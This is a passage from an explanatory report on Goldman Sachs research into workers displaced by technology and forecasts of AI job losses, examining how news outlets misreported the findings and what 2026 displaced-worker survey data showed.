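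The forecast and the count also cover different people. If an accounting firm with 12 employees buys new software and lets two bookkeepers go, the bookkeepers are displaced workers in Goldman's sense, but Challenger's staff will never hear of them. Challenger's count, however, includes jobs cut only to pay for AI.

March was not a typical month either. The same comparison would give 42% of the forecast's average pace in May and just over 1% in October, though the ten-year outlook had not changed that much in between. According to 中财网, the total since 2023 had reached 214,218 by the end of November, which is about 2% of 11 million.

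Government data could not settle the matter any better, since 92,000 people a month would have been only 5% of March's layoffs and discharges.

Briggs and Dong forecast that about 6–7% of US workers would lose their jobs if AI raised productivity by 15%, so a fair test would start with productivity. 赵 reported that by October 2026 only 23% of US organisations had built AI into any of their regular work, and Goldman thought most of the productivity gain was still to come. The formula predicts few displaced workers at that stage. A large, measured productivity gain from AI with much less job loss than 0.5 percentage points for each 1% would be evidence against it. If the gain never comes, the forecast will have been wrong because its productivity assumption was wrong.

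Goldman's economists recommend watching AI-related layoffs as an early signal, because past technologies shrank occupations mainly by increasing the number of workers who left. But AI may be affecting hiring first, as the ADP payroll records suggest. Fortune reported in March that companies that discussed AI in connection with their workforce had cut job openings by 12% over the past year, compared with 8% for all companies.

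### Reasons to expect slower change

Neil Thompson, who studies technology and work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said on the Goldman podcast in June that AI's abilities were growing very fast but that jobs would change much more slowly. An AI system may be able to answer a patient's question, but it first needs access to private medical records. Someone then has to make it reliable enough for the task, and running it may cost more than paying a person. Large companies will complete these steps before small ones, and some tasks may never be worth automating. Thompson said companies had automated only a fraction of the routine tasks that people in the 1980s thought computers could take over.

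He also compared AI with a spreadsheet, which does a narrow range of things but never multiplies wrongly, so a company can let it run unchecked. AI does far more but makes mistakes, so someone has to check its work. Lichtenberg reported in November that Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, had made a similar argument. Narayanan expects jobs to contain more checking and supervision around a smaller core of tasks. The political writer Richard Hanania suggested that another reason for delay is that managers like having people to boss around and don't want to feel guilty about firing them.

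Slow adoption doesn't necessarily contradict Goldman's forecast. If companies take 20 years to adopt AI instead of ten, the same 15 million workers lose their jobs at half the pace, and unemployment rises less. The total falls only if some of the automation never happens. Thompson expects that some of it won't, but he gave no number and said it was too early to know whether AI would cause a lot of unemployment.

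His work with the economist David Autor examines how technology changes pay, which a count of displaced workers does not measure. When a technology takes over the most expert part of a job, more people can do what remains, and pay falls. Satellite navigation did this to taxi drivers, whose main skill had been knowing the streets. There are now many more drivers, counting those who work for Uber, and they earn less. When technology takes over the least expert part, the opposite happens. Spell-checkers left proofreaders with the harder work of judging arguments and evidence, so fewer people could do the job and those who could earned more.

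Goldman's list of 25 disrupted occupations includes proofreaders but not taxi drivers. A forecast of displacement would have included the proofreaders who lost their jobs, but not the taxi drivers who kept theirs at lower pay.

### Whether new jobs will keep pace

Briggs believes the economy will eventually create enough jobs for everyone AI displaces. He noted that the US creates about 30 million jobs and loses 29 million every year. Raising job creation by 5% would add 1.5 million jobs a year, or 15 million over ten years, which equals the number of workers he estimates AI could displace. He and Dong noted that only 40% of workers are in occupations that existed 85 years ago, and more than 6 million work in computer occupations that did not exist 30 to 40 years ago.

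Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, doubts that history is so reassuring. He told the podcast that "there is no general law of economics" making job creation match job destruction. In the 1950s and 1960s, new kinds of work appeared faster than machines eliminated old ones, and wages rose quickly. By his account, too little new work has appeared since about 1980 for people without a college degree. Their wages stagnated or fell, and a smaller share of men in this group now have jobs.

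This is a serious objection to Briggs's use of the long record, because an average over 80 years can hide decades in which many people were worse off. The average also does not show that the people who lost the old jobs got the new ones. File clerks who lost their jobs in 1995, for example, did not usually become web developers.

Acemoglu nevertheless expected limited losses in the near term, "less than two to four percent" within five years. Four percent of the workforce is almost 7 million people. His estimate is of net losses, after subtracting new jobs, so it isn't necessarily milder than the 9% from Goldman's Briggs, which is a gross figure. Briggs expects the net loss to be zero in the long run. If AI displaced 9% of workers and new jobs absorbed two-thirds of them, the net loss would be 3%, which is within Acemoglu's limit but much worse than Briggs expects.

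Acemoglu set the limit that low because companies lacked reliable, easy-to-use AI products to adopt at scale. He made an exception for programming, where the models were already good and users knew how to check them. He thought the most exposed workers were the 8 or 9 million in customer service and back-office jobs. His argument about products could go out of date quickly, and he said that AI agents might make such products easier to build.

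He was much less certain about the next 10 to 15 years, but expected larger losses unless companies invested more in AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. His biggest uncertainty was robots, because physical tasks make up about half of US work, and AI that could do them would expose far more jobs than chatbots would.

### Forecasts of far larger losses

The McKinsey Global Institute has made a projection close to Goldman's. It expects that 6 to 16 million US workers may need to change occupation by 2035, or about 7% of employees at the midpoint. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a much worse forecast in May 2025, saying AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years.

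Much of this disagreement is about speed, judging by Goldman's own ratios. If each 1% productivity gain from technology raises unemployment by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points at the peak, a 15% gain that arrived almost at once would raise it by 4.5 to 6 points. That would take unemployment from March's 4.3% to roughly 9% to 10%, the bottom of Amodei's range. If the same gain were spread over ten years, the increase would stay below 1 point. For unemployment to reach the upper half of his range, AI would have to raise productivity by much more than 15%, or eliminate more jobs for each 1% gain than earlier technologies did.

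Hanania wrote in November 2026 that it was hard to see any movement toward Amodei's numbers, and the unemployment rate so far supports him. By then, Amodei had begun to stress that automation can increase demand for the work that remains. He said that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%. The five years in his original forecast end in May 2030, well before Goldman's ten-year transition would be over.

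## How US and European outlets reported the study

The Italian agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor published *US planned job cuts rise in March* (2026), a summary in English, 29 minutes after Challenger released its count on 2 April. The British wire Sharecast News (2026) followed four minutes later. Both reported only the figures. Sharecast News included that employers had blamed AI for roughly a quarter of the cuts, while Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor did not mention AI. Neither could connect the cuts to Goldman's study, which came out four days later.

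### Who covered the study, and when

Sor's article for Business Insider was online by 11:15 a.m. in New York on Monday 6 April, the day Mei and Rindels published their note. In the headline, Business Insider warned of a "yearslong pay cut" for displaced workers. At 1:10 p.m. Fortune published Lichtenberg's report on Peng's separate estimate of jobs lost to AI. Lichtenberg's article on the 40-year study followed at 3:58 p.m. In it, he argued that recent graduates might be best equipped to cope.

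Wallace opened her CNN article by mentioning low income, late home-buying and a lower chance of marriage. Other sites republished her article and Sor's Business Insider article. Wallace's appeared, for example, on the website of KTVZ, a television station in Oregon.

The Wall Street Journal evidently covered the study too, since Wilkins credited it for a quotation from the note in his Futurism article, *People Who Lose Their Job to AI Are in for a World*. He thought the findings would surprise few workers and spent much of the article on how governments could respond.

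Yahoo Finance addressed its article to laid-off tech workers, and smaller outlets did much the same. HR Grapevine published *'FOBO'*, short for "fear of becoming obsolete", on 7 April, and Tech Newsday published *AI layoffs are leading to longer job searches and lower pay* (2026) on 8 April. QOSHE's *If you lose your job to AI, it’s even harder to bounce* (2026) is a repost of a Fast Company article from 9 April. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Layoff Warning* is undated but uses much of the same material.

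### Thin coverage in Europe

Few European outlets seem to have reported the study. Those that did include IBTimes UK and the US edition of HR Grapevine, a British trade site for human resources managers. Local reports in French, German, Spanish or Italian are hard to find, although some may be behind paywalls. The job-cut report was covered more widely, probably because newswires report it every month as a market indicator, whereas banks send research notes to clients first.

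The British coverage was also derivative, since IBTimes UK, HR Grapevine and the technology site Tech Newsday are unlikely to have arrived at the same details and errors independently. All three called Mei a "strategist", though he is an economist, and left out his co-author Rindels. They cited the same cuts at Block and Oracle, quoted or paraphrased the same remarks by Andy Challenger and JPMorgan Chase head Jamie Dimon, and made the same mistake about technology job cuts.

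IBTimes UK, Tech Newsday and HR Grapevine probably all drew on Yahoo Finance. IBTimes UK said Yahoo Finance had interviewed Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, whose views Tech Newsday also reported. HR Grapevine's opening, about Goldman's "blunt warning" to tech workers, closely matches Yahoo Finance's headline. The three articles' agreement is therefore no better evidence of what Goldman found than a single article would be.

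Neither British site discussed whether the result would hold in Britain. Mei and Rindels studied only American workers, and how badly losing a job affects someone depends partly on unemployment benefits, notice periods and how readily local employers hire. The closest HR Grapevine came to a European angle was an item on Ericsson cutting about 1,600 jobs in Sweden.

### What each outlet emphasised

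| Article | Main message | 6–7% forecast | Challenger's job cuts | Says the study covers past technologies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sor, Business Insider | A pay cut lasting years | Up to 7% over 10 years | No | Yes |
| Lichtenberg, Fortune | Young workers cope better | Over a decade | No | Yes |
| Wallace, CNN | Lasting damage to pay, homes and marriage | No period given | No | Yes |
| Wilkins, Futurism | Hardship that policy could prevent | No | No | Yes |
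| HR Grapevine | Tech workers fear becoming obsolete | No | Technology only | No |
| Tech Newsday | People losing jobs to AI step down | No | Technology only | No |
| IBTimes UK | A warning to tech workers | No | Technology only | No |

Four writers told readers that the study was historical, and none of them cited Challenger's figures. The three outlets that used those figures didn't mention the history. This is probably not a coincidence, since a writer who explains that the evidence concerns people who lost their jobs to technology from 1980 onwards has less reason to bring in last month's layoffs at Dell.

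No article in the table gave the total of 60,620 job cuts or the 15,341 that employers attributed to AI. The three that covered both the job cuts and the study used Challenger's figures for technology companies, 18,720 for March and about 52,000 for the quarter.

Goldman's note reported the pay cut, the delayed homes and marriages, the better results for young workers and the benefits of retraining, so outlets could legitimately focus on any of them. A parent could still finish Fortune's article reassured about her 24-year-old son and CNN's worried that he would never buy a house. The wealth and housing results are bad news for fairly young workers, since they concern people displaced between 25 and 35. Lichtenberg reported them too, a few paragraphs before the passage on how well the young adapt. Both findings can be true, because a younger worker can lose less pay than an older one and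 still buy a home later than friends who kept their jobs.

### Technology-displaced workers are not tech workers

IBTimes UK described the study as a warning to "technology workers" hit by AI layoffs, and HR Grapevine described it as a warning to tech workers being displaced by AI. Goldman's category of workers displaced by technology is based on occupation, not industry, so it could include a bank teller.

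Many laid-off tech workers would not count as displaced by technology in the Goldman Sachs study. Suppose a web developer lost her job in 2001, when the dot-com bubble burst. Web development was a new occupation and kept growing, so Mei and Rindels would presumably have put her among the "other displaced workers", who earned almost as much in their next job.

The warning may still apply to some tech workers in 2026. Briggs said in a Goldman Sachs article that March that technology's share of US employment had fallen below its long-term trend, and he thought AI had contributed. If AI is now shrinking programming as an occupation, a laid-off programmer may be in the typist's position, but a recruiter or salesperson at the same company may not be, since their prospects depend on what is happening to their own occupations. The error also meant that an insurance claims clerk, who has more reason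 than most to worry about AI, could easily skip the warning because it was addressed to tech workers.

IBTimes UK added that pay cuts were "almost inevitable". Goldman reported an average loss of just over 3%, which does not show how many people took a cut. If one worker's pay falls by 15% and two others each get a 3% rise, the average is a 3% loss, although most of them earn more than before.

### Where the 40% came from

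All three articles that gave the March figure for job cuts at technology companies reported it as 40% higher than a year earlier, but 40% is the increase for the whole first quarter. The increase for March was 24%, from 15,055 in March 2025.

The wording of the Challenger, Gray & Christmas report made the mistake easy to make. One sentence gave both the March figure and the quarterly total, and the next began "That is an increase of 40%", which a hurried reader could apply to either number. The increase is in the quarterly total, because the sentence goes on to compare it with 37,097 cuts in "the same period last year", which is more than the March figure of 18,720.

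IBTimes UK called March's 18,720 cuts the highest first-quarter total since 2023, and HR Grapevine and Tech Newsday both described the number as a year-to-date record. But the number covered only March, and January and February had tens of thousands more cuts. Bloomberg correctly reported the March increase as more than 24%, and CFO Dive attributed the 40% figure to the quarter.

The same three outlets described companies' announced job cuts as completed layoffs. IBTimes UK wrote that over 52,000 US tech employees "were laid off" in the quarter.

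HR Grapevine linked "a good portion" of the 52,000 technology job cuts to AI adoption. That may be true, but employers in all industries attributed 27,645 cuts to AI in the first quarter, which would be at most 53% of the technology total even if all of them were at technology companies. In its list of recent cuts, HR Grapevine attributed Dell's, about 11,000 jobs or 10% of its workforce, to "ongoing efficiency measures" without mentioning AI.

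IBTimes UK added to the confusion by reporting, just before the quarterly total of 52,000, that Oracle had laid off up to 30,000 people in the US, Mexico and elsewhere on 1 April. Readers could reasonably assume that the total included these layoffs, but Oracle had given Challenger's staff no figure to count, 1 April falls outside the first quarter, and an unknown share of the 30,000 worked outside the US.

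### Slower growth, lower pay or a pay cut

Lichtenberg quoted Goldman's sentence on the gap of nearly 10 percentage points in real earnings growth, and Sor paraphrased it accurately. Wallace wrote instead that after ten years, technology-displaced workers' earnings were "10 percentage points below" those of other workers, which describes a gap in pay rather than in pay growth. Wilkins wrote that their earnings grew "nearly 10 percent slower".

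The table applies these versions to the earlier example, in which two workers start on $60,000 and the one who keeps her job gets a real rise of 25%, to $75,000.

| Version | Displaced worker's pay after ten years | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman: growth 10 percentage points lower | $69,000 | $6,000 |
| CNN, read as pay 10% lower | $67,500 | $7,500 |
| Futurism: growth 10% slower | $73,500 | $1,500 |

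Wilkins understated the loss by three-quarters, even though the article's headline included the phrase "a World of Pain". He also called his comparison group "peers" without making clear whether he meant people who had kept their jobs or people who had lost them for other reasons. The gap Goldman found was only half as large for the second of these groups.

CNN's error looks small here only because both workers start on the same salary. Suppose the displaced worker was a typist earning $40,000, while the average person who never lost a job earned $60,000. If her pay grows by 15% and theirs by 25%, she ends up on $46,000 and they end up on $75,000. She earns 39% less than they do, but most of that gap existed before she lost her job. Goldman avoided the problem of different starting salaries by measuring growth, but Wallace's wording reintroduces it.

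The "yearslong pay cut" in Business Insider's headline is harder to judge. Goldman did find that technology-displaced workers started their next jobs on just over 3% less on average, but it did not find that their pay stayed below its old level for years, as a literal reading of the headline would suggest. In the example, the displaced worker earns $9,000 more ten years after losing her job than she did before, but probably $6,000 less than if she had kept it.

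Wallace made a smaller slip about recessions, writing of "a 5-percentage-point likelihood of subsequent joblessness". That sounds like a 5% chance of losing another job. Goldman's figure was how much more a recession raised that risk for technology-displaced workers than for other displaced workers. For example, if a recession raised the risk from 25% to 40% for technology-displaced workers and from 20% to 30% for the others, the increases would be 15 and 10 points, a difference of 5 points.

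Wilkins also went beyond the evidence when he wrote that technological upheaval "can have a permanent impact" on what companies will pay for certain skills. Goldman's headline results cover only the first ten years after the job loss. A worker displaced at 30 would then be 40, with most of her career still ahead, and her pay could catch up or fall further behind.

### A study of the past under headlines about AI

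CNN's headline began "Losing your job to AI", and Futurism and Fast Company ran similarly worded headlines. Tech Newsday went furthest, reporting that AI layoffs "are leading to" longer job searches and lower pay. Goldman had not measured this, since its ten-year results came from people who had lost their jobs by about 2016.

Goldman's economists did raise the subject of AI. In the sentence that both Wallace and Wilkins quoted, they wrote that the patterns "suggest" that displacement by AI "could" impose lasting costs. Most headline writers dropped both hedges.

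Some articles gave context that their headlines lacked. Wallace explained that the economists had "turned to the recent past" and described how they did it, and Wilkins mentioned the spread of computers in the 1980s. People who saw only the headline in a news feed missed this context. Tech Newsday and IBTimes UK did not mention the 40 years of data at all, and both presented a finding about earlier workers as a description of people at Block and Oracle.

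In the article reposted by QOSHE, Fast Company began more carefully, acknowledging that economists don't yet know how AI will change the most vulnerable jobs. But in the summary under the headline, it said that workers hit hard by AI "will take longer" to find a new job.

These outlets may have guessed right about the direction. Goldman's first results for people who had lost AI-exposed jobs came out in late October, and Lichtenberg reported that they resembled the historical pattern. But the outlets were still guessing in April, and readers had no way to know that they weren't reporting a measured result.

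### What the extra numbers suggested

The outlets that added Challenger's technology figures gave readers a specific group of workers to see as victims. HR Grapevine followed Goldman's passage on occupational downgrading with the statement that this "scenario is already playing out across the sector", and then cited the 52,000 job cuts. That figure showed that technology companies were shrinking their staff, but not whether the people who left took worse jobs, as in Goldman's scenario.

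Quotations from executives strengthened the impression. HR Grapevine quoted Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, saying that a much smaller team could do more with the tools his company was building, and Tech Newsday reported Ahuja's view that automation can compress days of work into hours. Both had just overseen the cutting of 40% of Block's staff, so they had good reason to describe AI as a capable replacement. HR Grapevine also cited a KPMG finding that four in ten workers count losing their job to AI among their main fears, nearly twice the share a year earlier. This fear matters to employers, but it is not evidence about anyone's prospects, and coverage like this may have added to it.

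The 6–7% forecast made the number of people who would lose their jobs seem large and settled. Wallace gave it as about 11 million people and left out the ten-year period Goldman Sachs had given in March, so readers couldn't tell whether to expect those losses by the end of the year or by 2036. Sor and Lichtenberg both included the period, though Sor gave only the top of the range, "as many as 7%".

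An article that reports both the forecast and the scarring results could also lead readers to multiply them and conclude that 11 million people would each lose 10 points of earnings growth. Goldman did not make that calculation, and it would be shaky. The 11 million include young, well-educated people in cities, and such people had lost about half as much as other displaced workers in the past. The forecast also assumes a productivity gain that had not yet happened.

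In Business Insider, Sor reported a third number, Peng's estimate that AI had reduced new job growth by around 16,000 a month. This wording was close to Goldman Sachs's later in April, when the bank described the effect as a "modest net drag" on the labour market. Both descriptions were clearer than Fortune's headline that AI was "cutting" the jobs.

### Two Fortune headlines about Gen Z

At 1:10 p.m. on 6 April, Fortune reported in a headline that Gen Z was "taking the brunt" of AI's job losses. Less than three hours later, it reported in the headline of another article by the same writer that Gen Z "isn't the most at risk". Generation Z usually means people born from 1997 to 2012, who were then 13 to 29.

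The first article was about Peng's note on whose jobs were disappearing. Lichtenberg reported that in the occupations where AI was most able to replace people, the gap between the unemployment rates of workers under 30 and those aged 31 to 50 had widened sharply compared with the years before the pandemic. The second article was about Mei and Rindels' note on how people fare after losing a job to technology. They found that younger workers had done better than older ones. In its summary for heads of human resources, the CHRO Association separated the two questions as "who loses work next" and "what happens after displacement".

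Both findings can be true. In an industry with 1,000 younger workers and 1,000 older ones, for example, AI might eliminate the jobs of 60 younger workers and 20 older ones. If each displaced younger worker earned $20,000 less over the next decade than she otherwise would have, and each older one $40,000 less, the younger group would lose $1.2 million in total and the older group $800,000. Younger workers would lose more as a group, even though each displaced older worker would lose twice as much as a displaced younger one.

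Each young worker who loses a job loses half as much as an older one, so if the two groups are the same size, the young bear more of the total loss when they are more than twice as likely to lose their jobs. Neither of Goldman's notes, as Fortune reported them, included the ratio of the two groups' job-loss rates, so they don't show which generation AI was hurting more.

Each headline also went beyond the evidence in its note. Peng's comparison stopped at age 50, so it could not show that the young were faring worse than people in their fifties and sixties. A caption in the first article described most of the 16,000 lost jobs as "Gen Z-centric", but the gaps in unemployment and pay that Lichtenberg reported don't show how those losses were split by age.

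The second headline had a more basic problem, because Mei and Rindels' data included nobody born after the 1980s. The study showed that earlier generations had adapted well when they were young, and Lichtenberg correctly quoted the economists as saying this was true "in the past". But the headline applied the finding to people who were still at school, or not yet born, when most of those careers were under way.

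Goldman is partly responsible, because Mei and Rindels contrasted their result with the fear that AI will hurt new graduates most, although they had studied only people who had already held a job. Lichtenberg repeated the contrast and wrote that the data defied "the prevailing narrative", which he had presented in his own article at lunchtime. Neither article mentioned the note covered in the other, though a sentence about it in each would have spared readers the apparent contradiction.

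Near the end of the first article, Lichtenberg also made the hopeful claim that Gen Z was the generation most at home with AI tools and was already adapting, even though this wasn't yet visible in Goldman's estimates. The article included no data to support this. The claim may be right, but it is also possible that the estimates show no benefit because there is none.

### Retraining as good news

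The outlets differed widely in how they covered the study's most hopeful finding, which was about retraining. Lichtenberg reported it in full, including the condition that workers had taken a vocational or technical course within three years of losing their jobs. Sor gave the numbers without that condition, but quoted the economists' cautious summary that retraining could help workers earn "modestly higher wages". Wallace mentioned retraining without numbers, and Tech Newsday left it out.

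The CHRO Association reported that retrained workers had achieved "2 percentage points greater wage growth" but did not say that Goldman's figure was the total over a decade. A manager could easily read it as 2 points a year. On a $60,000 salary, Goldman's figure would be worth about $1,200 a year by the end of the decade, while an extra 2% every year would be worth more than $13,000 a year.

IBTimes UK presented the result as advice, reporting that Goldman wanted displaced tech workers to learn new skills and understand "emerging tools". That sounds more like Andy Challenger, who said in the March job-cut report that workers should get to know AI, including how to write prompts. Learning to write prompts may be sensible, but the workers in Goldman's study had taken vocational and technical courses in earlier decades, so their results are not evidence that it helps.

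### The objection to "scarring"

Of these writers, only Wilkins objected to the word "scarring", which he thought made a social outcome sound natural. He suggested compulsory severance pay, placement programmes, taxes on automation and democratic control over decisions at work. He wrote that the US mostly lacks such policies but does not have to remain without them.

Goldman's results partly support him. Displaced workers did worse in recessions, which governments can try to shorten. Those who retrained did better, although the retraining may not have been the reason. The size of the loss seems to depend on more than the technology, so an article is misleading if it presents a loss of 10 percentage points as what happens to people who lose their jobs to machines.

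The word "scar" is easier to defend. Economists also say that recessions leave scars, and few of them think policy can do nothing about recessions. In ordinary speech, too, a scar can come from an attack or from a careless employer's machine, and calling it a scar doesn't excuse whoever caused it. The metaphor conveys that the harm outlasts the event, which is what Mei and Rindels were measuring. A more neutral phrase, such as "long-term earnings losses", would convey nearly the same meaning.

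Wilkins also wrote that his policies can "drastically change these outcomes" but cited no evidence that they do. Severance pay would cover some of the time without work. Technology-displaced workers spent an extra month looking for a job, which means about $5,000 in lost pay for someone earning $60,000 a year. Severance would not directly address the slower pay growth in the years that followed. Placement programmes might help with that if they steered people away from more routine work. A tax on automation, or giving workers a say in it, would mainly affect how many people lost their jobs.

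Goldman's study can't show how much any of this would help, because everyone in it worked under American policies. The Swedish research on declining occupations can't show this either, because it included people who never lost their jobs. A better test would follow similar workers from the same shrinking occupations in several countries.

His stronger point is about who has to act. Lichtenberg ended by saying that older, "less mobile" workers should worry most, and IBTimes UK told displaced workers to learn new skills, so both left the worker to solve the problem. Governments and employers also decide how much a lost job costs, but most of these articles included little about what either could do beyond the retraining programmes that Goldman recommended.

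### The OECD's incident monitor

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body whose members are mostly rich countries, runs an online monitor of harm from AI. It distinguishes incidents, in which an AI system has led to harm, from hazards, in which one plausibly could. Software writes at least part of the entries. One entry, *AI-Driven Job Displacement Causes Lasting Socioeconomic Harm in the US*, deals with Goldman's study.

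The entry classes the study as an incident on the grounds that it provides "evidence of realized harm rather than potential harm" and that AI's role in causing the harm is "clear and central". Both statements are wrong, because the technologies of earlier decades harmed the workers in the study, and the economists wrote only that AI could do something similar. By the monitor's own distinction, the study describes a hazard. The entry names no AI system, employer or date of harm.

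News coverage probably contributed to the error. The entry's summary lists "depressed income, delayed home ownership, and reduced likelihood of marriage", almost the same words in the same order as the opening of Wallace's article. It also describes the effects as "impacting millions of workers". Goldman's study followed more than 20,000 people, but Wallace's third paragraph gave the forecast of 11 million displaced workers. If the software worked from her article, it seems to have merged that forecast with findings about the past and produced the claim that AI has already harmed millions.

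AI may well have harmed some workers by April 2026. Peng's estimate and the ADP payroll records both suggest that it did. An entry based on either would have fit the label better, though neither proves that AI was the cause.

The OECD marks the text as AI-generated and asks people not to report the monitor's information as the official view of the OECD or its members. That is a fair warning to anyone who reads the page, but it is less useful to a researcher who downloads the monitor's records to count AI incidents in 2026. The count would include the hardships of typists and photo processors who lost their jobs decades earlier.

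## What later data showed about workers who lost AI-exposed jobs

When journalists wrote in April 2026 about what happens to people who lose their jobs to AI, there was little data on them. The first large dataset came in August, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics published its survey of workers displaced from 2023 to 2025. In October, Mei used the survey in a follow-up to his study with Rindels.

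### Who counts as displaced

The Displaced Worker Supplement is a set of extra questions in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate. Interviewers have asked them every other January since 1984. The sample is about 60,000 households, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2024).

Interviewers first ask people aged 20 or over whether they lost or left a job in the last three calendar years because of a closure, a cutback or something similar. Those who say yes pick a specific reason. They count as displaced if their workplace closed or moved, their position was abolished or there was too little work, but not if a seasonal job ended, their own business failed or they chose "some other reason". The Bureau also leaves out the self-employed, so a freelance translator who lost all her clients to AI would not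 be counted as displaced.

Displaced workers then report when they lost the job, what it was, how long they had held it and what it paid, as well as how long they went without work and what they earn now. Some of the dates and salaries are probably wrong, because one member of a household can answer for another and the job may have ended three years earlier. Because the reasons for job loss don't include AI, researchers have to infer its role from the kind of job people lost.

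### More displaced workers, and fewer back at their old pay

| | January 2024 survey | January 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Workers displaced in the previous three years | 6.3 million | 7.4 million |
| Working again | 68.7% | 67.6% |
| Unemployed | 16.4% | 19.3% |
| Not in the labour force | 14.9% | 13.1% |
| *Long-tenured workers only* | | |
| Working again, aged 25–54 | 74.5% | 72.9% |
| Working again, aged 55–64 | 55.3% | 57.3% |
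| Working again, aged 65 and over | 34.4% | 38.6% |
| Earning at least their old pay (full-time workers) | 62% | 49% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) reports 7.4 million displaced workers, 1.2 million more (before rounding) than the previous survey but fewer than the 8.6 million of 2019 to 2021, which included the first waves of the pandemic. Both surveys in the table cover 2023, so the increase mostly reflects more job losses in 2024 and 2025 than in 2021 and 2022. About 1.4 million of the displaced workers were unemployed in January 2026, roughly 400,000 more than two years earlier.

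The Bureau gives most of its detail for the 3.3 million long-tenured workers, who had been with their employer for at least three years. Losing a job can be especially harmful to these workers because they have built skills that other employers can't use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Long-Tenured Displaced Workers* (2018). About 66% of them were working again in January 2026, an ordinary rate that falls between those in the Bureau's *Sixty-one percent of workers displaced in 2011–2013 were reemployed in January 2014* (2014) and *Seventy percent of workers displaced from 2017 to 2019 were reemployed* (2020).

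Older workers were much less likely to be back at work, partly because many had stopped looking. In January 2024, according to calculations from the Bureau's detailed tables, 53% of those aged 65 and over had left the labour force, compared with 9% of those aged 25 to 54. Among people who were working or looking for work, 28% of those aged 65 and over were unemployed, compared with 23% of those aged 55 to 64 and 18% of those aged 25 to 54. Unemployment rates therefore differed far less by age than reemployment rates did.

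The fall from 62% to 49% is the most worrying figure in the release. It covers only long-tenured workers who lost a full-time job and had found another, so it leaves out those who were still searching or had taken part-time work. It also doesn't show how much less the other 51% earned.

Part of the fall may have little to do with the new jobs themselves. The Bureau appears to compare pay without adjusting for inflation, and unadjusted pay was growing unusually fast in 2022. Someone who lost a $60,000 job in 2021 could match that salary in January 2024 partly because employers had raised pay generally. By early 2026 pay was growing more slowly, so displaced workers got less of this help. If the Bureau doesn't adjust for inflation, more than half of these workers were also earning less than before in real terms, because some of the 49% had only just matched their old salary.

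Lichtenberg wrote that the pay losses Goldman had found in the past were "already showing up in the broader data". The data show that displaced workers in general were doing worse on pay, but they don't show how much AI contributed. Manufacturing workers, for instance, accounted for 215,000 of the 746,000 additional long-tenured displaced workers.

The reasons for job loss look more like what one would expect from AI. Employers had abolished the positions of 44.4% of the long-tenured workers, up from 37.5%, and this group made up about two-thirds of the increase. An employer abolishes a claims clerk's position if software takes over her work, but companies also abolish positions when they merge departments, as do federal agencies when they shrink. People whose positions were abolished already had more trouble finding work before AI became a common explanation for layoffs. In January 2024,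 58% of them were working again, compared with 70% of those who had lost jobs to closures or a lack of work.

A breakdown by occupation gives little sign that office workers had fallen behind. Of the long-tenured workers displaced from sales and office jobs, 69.2% were working again in January 2026, up from 67.0% two years before. The rate for service jobs, such as cooking and cleaning, fell from 73.5% to 65.2%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats both changes as too small to distinguish from chance. But the share of displaced professionals who were unemployed rose to 20.4%. These groups are also very broad. "Sales and office" includes both bill collectors, whose work AI can largely do, and shop assistants, whose work is more physical.

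### Mei's follow-up

In his note of 29 October, Mei compared people who had lost AI-exposed jobs with other displaced workers, using the records of more than 15,000 people who had lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. Those who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer than other displaced workers to find new ones, and a year after the job loss they were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed. Mei called these effects "comparable in magnitude" to those of earlier technologies. Lichtenberg reported the results the next day.

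Workers aged 35 and over who lost AI-exposed jobs took about five weeks longer than other displaced workers to return to full-time work, and younger ones took about three weeks longer. On a $60,000 salary, that is about $5,800 in lost pay for an older worker and $3,500 for a younger one. The younger workers also held fewer temporary jobs before returning to full-time work and were less likely to hold a second job alongside the new one. Mei thought they might adapt more flexibly to AI, which he found encouraging given the fears about recent graduates.

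The meaning of the age result depends on which workers Mei used for comparison. If he compared each age group with other displaced workers of the same age, the extra two weeks are a delay particular to older workers from AI-exposed jobs. If he compared both groups with displaced workers of all ages, some of the five weeks comes from the longer search that older people tend to face after losing any job.

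Lichtenberg also cited the Bureau's reemployment rates as evidence of "the same age gap". They are weak support for Mei's result, which divides workers at 35, because the Bureau's youngest group in that comparison is 25 to 54 and includes people on both sides of that line. Retirement explains much of the Bureau's gap, but it can hardly explain a difference between people of 30 and people of 40.

According to the subheading of Lichtenberg's article, the jobs these workers found were also exposed to AI. This is partly to be expected, because an accountant who loses her job usually looks for another in accounting. Staying in the field lets her keep using her skills and probably protects her pay for now. But if AI later reduces the number of accounting jobs, she may lose the second job for the same reason as the first.

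It also suggests that few of these workers took jobs building data centres. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, compared 208,000 job cuts blamed on AI with 319,000 new data-centre construction jobs. The country may gain more jobs than it loses, but construction work is not very exposed to AI, so people who moved from one exposed job to another did not fill those openings.

### What "a year later" can mean

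The interviews took place in January 2026, when someone who had lost her job in October 2025 had been without it for about three months. Only people who lost their jobs around the start of 2025 could describe their situation a full year later, so the finding about unemployment after a year can't be a direct observation of everyone who lost an AI-exposed job in 2025.

Mei may have used "a year later" loosely, to mean the January after the year of the job loss. In that case many of the workers had been searching for only a few months, and the 10 points largely reflect a slower start in finding jobs. Or he may have included people who lost their jobs in 2023 and 2024. Lichtenberg writes that Goldman expected to find the first effects in the newly released data for 2023 to 2025. Including the earlier years would allow enough time, but it would add many people who lost their jobs before employers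 attributed many cuts to AI. Challenger counted fewer than 17,000 AI-attributed cuts in 2023 and 2024 combined.

The short follow-up probably also makes the delay look smaller than it was. Suppose 20% of ordinary displaced workers and 30% of those from AI-exposed jobs are still searching after 12 months. If everyone in a group has the same chance of finding work each month, that chance is about 12.5% for the first group and 9.5% for the second. Their searches then last 8 and 10.5 months on average, a gap of two and a half months rather than one. A one-month gap is easier to reconcile with the 10-point gap if it was measured mainly among people who had already found jobs, or if a minority of the AI-exposed workers were stuck while the rest found work nearly as quickly as other displaced workers.

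### April's findings against the first results

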